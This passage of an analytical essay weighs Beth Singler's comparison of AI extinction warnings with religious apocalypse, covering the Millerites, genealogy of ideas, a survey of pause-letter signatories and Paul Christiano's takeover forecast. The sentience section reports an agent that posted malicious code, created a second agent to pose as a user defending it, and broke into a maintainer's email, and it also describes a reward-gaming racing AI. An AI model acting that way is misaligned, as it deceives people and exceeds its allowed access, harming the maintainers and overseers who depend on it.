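Singler wants the public to understand how stories affect our feelings, to think critically, and to acquire "theological nous" (good sense about religious ideas) and sociological frameworks. She thinks religious people and those who study religion are "perhaps uniquely placed" to help. She does not ask anyone to stop warning about AI.

Besides the lesson of the Millerites, Singler thinks theology can offer believers' long experience of relationships with non-human others, among whom she lists angels, demons, animals and fairies. She also thinks believers know how a shared faith can bind people to do good for their community. She told Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* that people who dismiss religion lose a chance to reflect on the collective and material side of their own talk about AI.

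Literacy in stories is the most useful of the four for judging the statements. An interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* pointed out that Tegmark and Bostrom tell wonderful stories about superintelligence, which makes the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. The skill should apply equally to the story that a cynical industry invents a monster to keep control of its business. That story also has villains, a hidden truth and an attractive simplicity.

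Singler describes critical thinking mainly as a defence against what chatbots tell us, and it would not help a reader decide whether Hinton is right. Her later work with Eiviler suggests that even this defence has limits. After Hurricane Helene, people shared AI-generated pictures of sad children with puppies. Some knew the pictures might be fake but said that nobody cared, because the pictures expressed what they already felt about the government.

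## Whether the religious comparison counts against the warnings

A story that matches a feeling or an old religious pattern can still be true, even though the fake hurricane pictures matched a feeling and were not real.

Someone who compares AI warnings with religion could be claiming that the warnings resemble apocalyptic stories, that they descend from those stories, or that they are doubtful as a result. None of these claims implies the next. Two groups that fear destruction can tell similar stories without ever having met, and chemistry is reliable even though it descended partly from alchemy.

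In her essay for Campbell and Cheong, Singler writes that the quarrel over AI parallels divisions within some faiths, and that Apocalyptic AI depends on older religious accounts for its "language, shapes, and tropes". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, also argue that such ideas descend from religion, and they see the influence even in the order of events. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to create a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life, much as Jesus reigns for a thousand years before the old Earth ends. But this evidence comes from Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books, not from the signatories of 2023. People can also borrow religious language without borrowing the belief. Singler reminded Farsight that Elon Musk warned in 2014 of "summoning the demon", but his worry could have come from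 engineering even if he took the image from religion.

Singler never writes that the risk of extinction is unreal. She asks whether we should be afraid, but instead of answering, she discusses the tools we have for thinking about it. Whether she still casts doubt on the warnings depends on how closely she follows her own method.

### Agnosticism and suspicion

Scholars who practise methodological agnosticism study a belief without ruling on whether it is true. They can describe how a congregation prays and what its members give up for their faith without deciding whether God exists. Singler and Eiviler take this approach in their 2025 chapter, citing the sociologist Eileen Barker. They give an example from Greenbelt, a Christian festival in Britain, where an audience member asked Singler whether AI would lead to "fake religions". She questioned the assumptions behind the word "fake".

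The chapter's other method is a "hermeneutic of suspicion", which means reading a claim for the interests behind it. A suspicious reader would ask what Sam Altman gained by signing the extinction statement. This is compatible with agnosticism, because a claim that serves someone's interests can still be true, as when a smoke alarm seller warns that houses burn down.

The methods conflict once a reader treats the interest as a reason to disbelieve the warnings, and Singler and Eiviler come close to doing this. They write that anthropologists learn not to pass judgement, but also that anthropologists' methods can "defuse" incendiary and potentially harmful accounts. They also link these methods to criti-hype, a charge that is itself a judgement.

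In the 2023 essay, Singler writes that theologians can recognise existential risk as "a more recent iteration" of their own apocalyptic accounts, and "therefore subject to some of the same flaws". The only flaw she names is taking nature for granted, which she illustrates with the Millerites. This passage stays within her agnostic method, because a scholar can criticise how believers behave without deciding whether the end is near. But "therefore" is too strong, because a new version of a story has the old flaws only if it keeps whatever caused them.

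Singler is not equally agnostic about the two camps: she writes of "actual harms" when describing the work of AI ethicists, but calls the existential risk account "a story". She could reply that algorithmic bias has already hurt people and extinction has not happened. That is a good reason to use different words, but it is also a judgement about evidence.

Agnosticism is easier to justify about God than about AI, because researchers can test whether AI systems deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them, while no fieldwork could settle whether God exists. A scholar of religion may reasonably leave such tests to others, but then we cannot judge from her comparison how worried to be.

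### Origins and truth

The most obvious objection is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, recounts an older dispute on this point. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is illegitimate because it is Christian eschatology in secular form. Moynihan calls this kind of attack "genealogical undermining".

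Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, replied in 1964 that the idea of progress arose because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. As people stopped thinking that God directed all of history from outside, they began to think that they made it themselves. The idea of progress took over a role that Christianity had created and then left empty. Blumenberg blamed the old religious promises for people later asking too much of the idea, for instance that it should reveal the purpose of history.

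On this view, an idea can fill a gap left by religion and still be sound within its limits. Moynihan mentions Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who wrote with great feeling about the eventual heat death of the universe, and suspects that part of Russell still felt entitled to eternal life. Even if Moynihan is right, Russell's disappointment doesn't affect whether the physics is correct.

Singler's best reply is that the origin of a belief matters when we rely on somebody's judgement. If a signatory would have expected catastrophe whatever the machines were like, because the surrounding culture is full of stories like Revelation and *The Terminator*, their alarm is weak evidence about the machines. This would be a good argument against signatories who had no other reasons for alarm.

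The religious comparison works badly against Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told an audience in Toronto that he and his peers had long assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than humans. The religious culture he grew up with was the same before and after he changed his mind, while the technology became much more capable.

Some people who take the risks seriously also dislike the religious tone. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanding extreme action that the evidence did not justify. Amodei signed the extinction statement, so he evidently thinks one can warn about the risk without using that language.

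### Extinction without a judgement

In a 2020 book on the history of human extinction as an idea, Moynihan argued that the idea is modern and quite distinct from religious apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, with a judgement on the wicked and a new world for the faithful. Extinction ends that order, because the physical universe carries on with no judge and nobody left to value anything. The extinction statement therefore warns of something close to the opposite of what Miller's followers hoped for.

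Singler could answer that she uses "apocalypse" in its everyday sense. Her description would then be correct, but it would have little religious content, and theologians have no special expertise in secular catastrophes.

She could find a better answer in the "if" clause of AI warnings, which does leave room for survivors. Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, describes this clause in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. He adds that talk of the end can reassure believers, who feel they are on the side of the power that will bring it about. This is an uncomfortably good fit for AI executives who warn about the technology while building it. But in Revelation the faithful live and the wicked perish, whereas an AI that shared human values would presumably spare its critics along with its builders, and one that did not might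 kill them all.

Moynihan has since moved some way towards Singler. He still separates extinction from apocalypse, but now thinks that remnants of the older idea of apocalypse can distort thinking about extinction, and that he may have overreached in the conclusion of his book. The distortion he describes at greatest length is the hopeful expectation that an aligned AI will bring history to a final and perfect state. He wants people to watch for these remnants when they discuss AI, but insists that the risks could still be real.

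### What the signatories had in mind

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it. They were computer science students at MIT and did the work for a course. They sent 143 emails, writing to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke personally with 21 signatories.

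Almost none of the signatories the students spoke to had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, but valued it as a public statement by technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told the students. A few shared the letter's concern with existential risk. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI. Many others cared more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots or the power of a few companies.

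Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, signed the pause letter, although his objections to AI are very similar to Singler's. He was angry that outsourced content moderators earn very little and get no psychological support for their disturbing work, and he thought it absurd to develop ever more complex AI during a climate emergency.

The sample is weak evidence about the signatories as a whole. Only about a quarter of the people the students emailed took part, MIT is overrepresented, and the students admit to "unabashed sampling bias". They also do not say how many people held each view. The interviews show that people could sign early without believing in an apocalypse, but not how common that belief was.

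The paper also unintentionally shows how religious comparisons arise. Struckman and Kupiec repeatedly blame the race between AI companies on Moloch, the child-devouring god of the ancient Near East, whom they take from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Of the signatories they discuss, only Max Tegmark used the name. A hasty reader could conclude that the signatories saw AI as the work of a demon, although most of the references to Moloch came from the students.

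Singler can reply that she writes about public stories, not private beliefs. Newspaper readers saw the letter and its famous names, but not Vardi's reservations. Singler also wrote mainly about the extinction statement, which is much harder to sign for unrelated reasons because it is a single sentence, with less to disagree with. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told the students, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this", but he was talking about the letter, which made many separate claims.

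### The sentience error

Singler mistakenly ties existential risk to "fully sentient" AI. This makes the religious comparison look stronger than it is, because a being with feelings and a will resembles a god more than a malfunctioning machine does.

Struckman and Kupiec quote the Future of Life Institute's 2022 explanation that the risk comes "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness, but from its competence". The main argument depends only on a system being capable and having the wrong goal. The students give the example of an AI playing a racing game, which may drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course if its designers tell it to maximise its score. The system can go wrong in this way without having feelings, and a similar mistake in a much more powerful system could do enormous harm.

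Field describes a real case that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano presented in Toronto. The UK AI Security Institute gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude a difficult challenge, and the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the code was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The maintainer would have had the same problem whether or not Claude feels anything.

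Singler could drop the word "sentient" and keep her comparison. Moynihan points out that late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham pictured God as an unlimited power not bound by human ideas of good. They distinguished what God had chosen to do from everything God could do, and Moynihan compares this with the distinction between aligned and unaligned AI. The signatories fear something much closer to Ockham's God than to a sentient robot.

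### Singler among the Doomers

In her 2025 talk for the Sea of Faith Network, Singler sets out her own objections to AI, none of which concerns extinction. She dislikes its harm to the environment and its reliance on workers in economically struggling countries to perfect language and image systems. She also prefers not to use large language models because companies built them from the work of authors they never consulted, which she calls plagiarism.

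Singler is gloomier about the future of knowledge, the subject on which she places herself near the Doomers. She compares AI-written text to bindweed, a climbing weed that strangles other plants, and warns of a "downward spiral of human development". She had found AI-generated theological essays attributed to an invented Cambridge professor of divinity, and she sent an anonymised version to theologians she knew at the university. They disliked it, and one wondered whether AI had helped to write it. She worries about readers who come across such "professors" without any explanation of what they are.

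Singler's own warning can also be read as an apocalyptic narrative, with a garden, an invader, a coming decline and a call for people to pay attention. That would be a poor reason to dismiss it. A sensible critic would ask how much machine-written text there is online and whether it drives out human expertise. People who warn of extinction deserve the same kind of factual questions.

### Christiano's forecast

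Paul Christiano has since made a dated forecast, which the 2023 statements lacked. He helped to develop the technique of training AI on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defines a takeover, as quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that humans make today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen against the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

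A forecaster who gives an event even odds expects it not to happen half the time, so Christiano's forecast would not be proved wrong if nothing has happened by November 2029, though he may look like another William Miller. Christiano also hopes that governments will slow AI down and so lower the risk. A critic could fairly complain that these points make the forecast very hard to refute, and the Millerites also had explanations after their prediction failed in October 1844.

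The better test is what each man based his forecast on. Miller calculated his from the Book of Daniel, so no news from America in 1843 could have made his arithmetic more or less convincing. Christiano changed his mind because of recent events. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

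A week after the first lecture, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His reasons included hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Mathematicians can check those results, but people who accept every proof can still dispute the much bigger step from proving theorems to taking over the world.

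Singler would also look at what Christiano wants people to do, since she thinks prophecy is largely about action. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. This advice also depends on facts about who can get into the companies' computers. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that unsophisticated intruders recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

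The comparison with failed prophets would fit Christiano if he kept announcing new dates after AI progress had stalled or researchers had learned to control these systems reliably. An anthropologist would be well placed to document that, but nobody can tell from the form of his warning whether it will happen.
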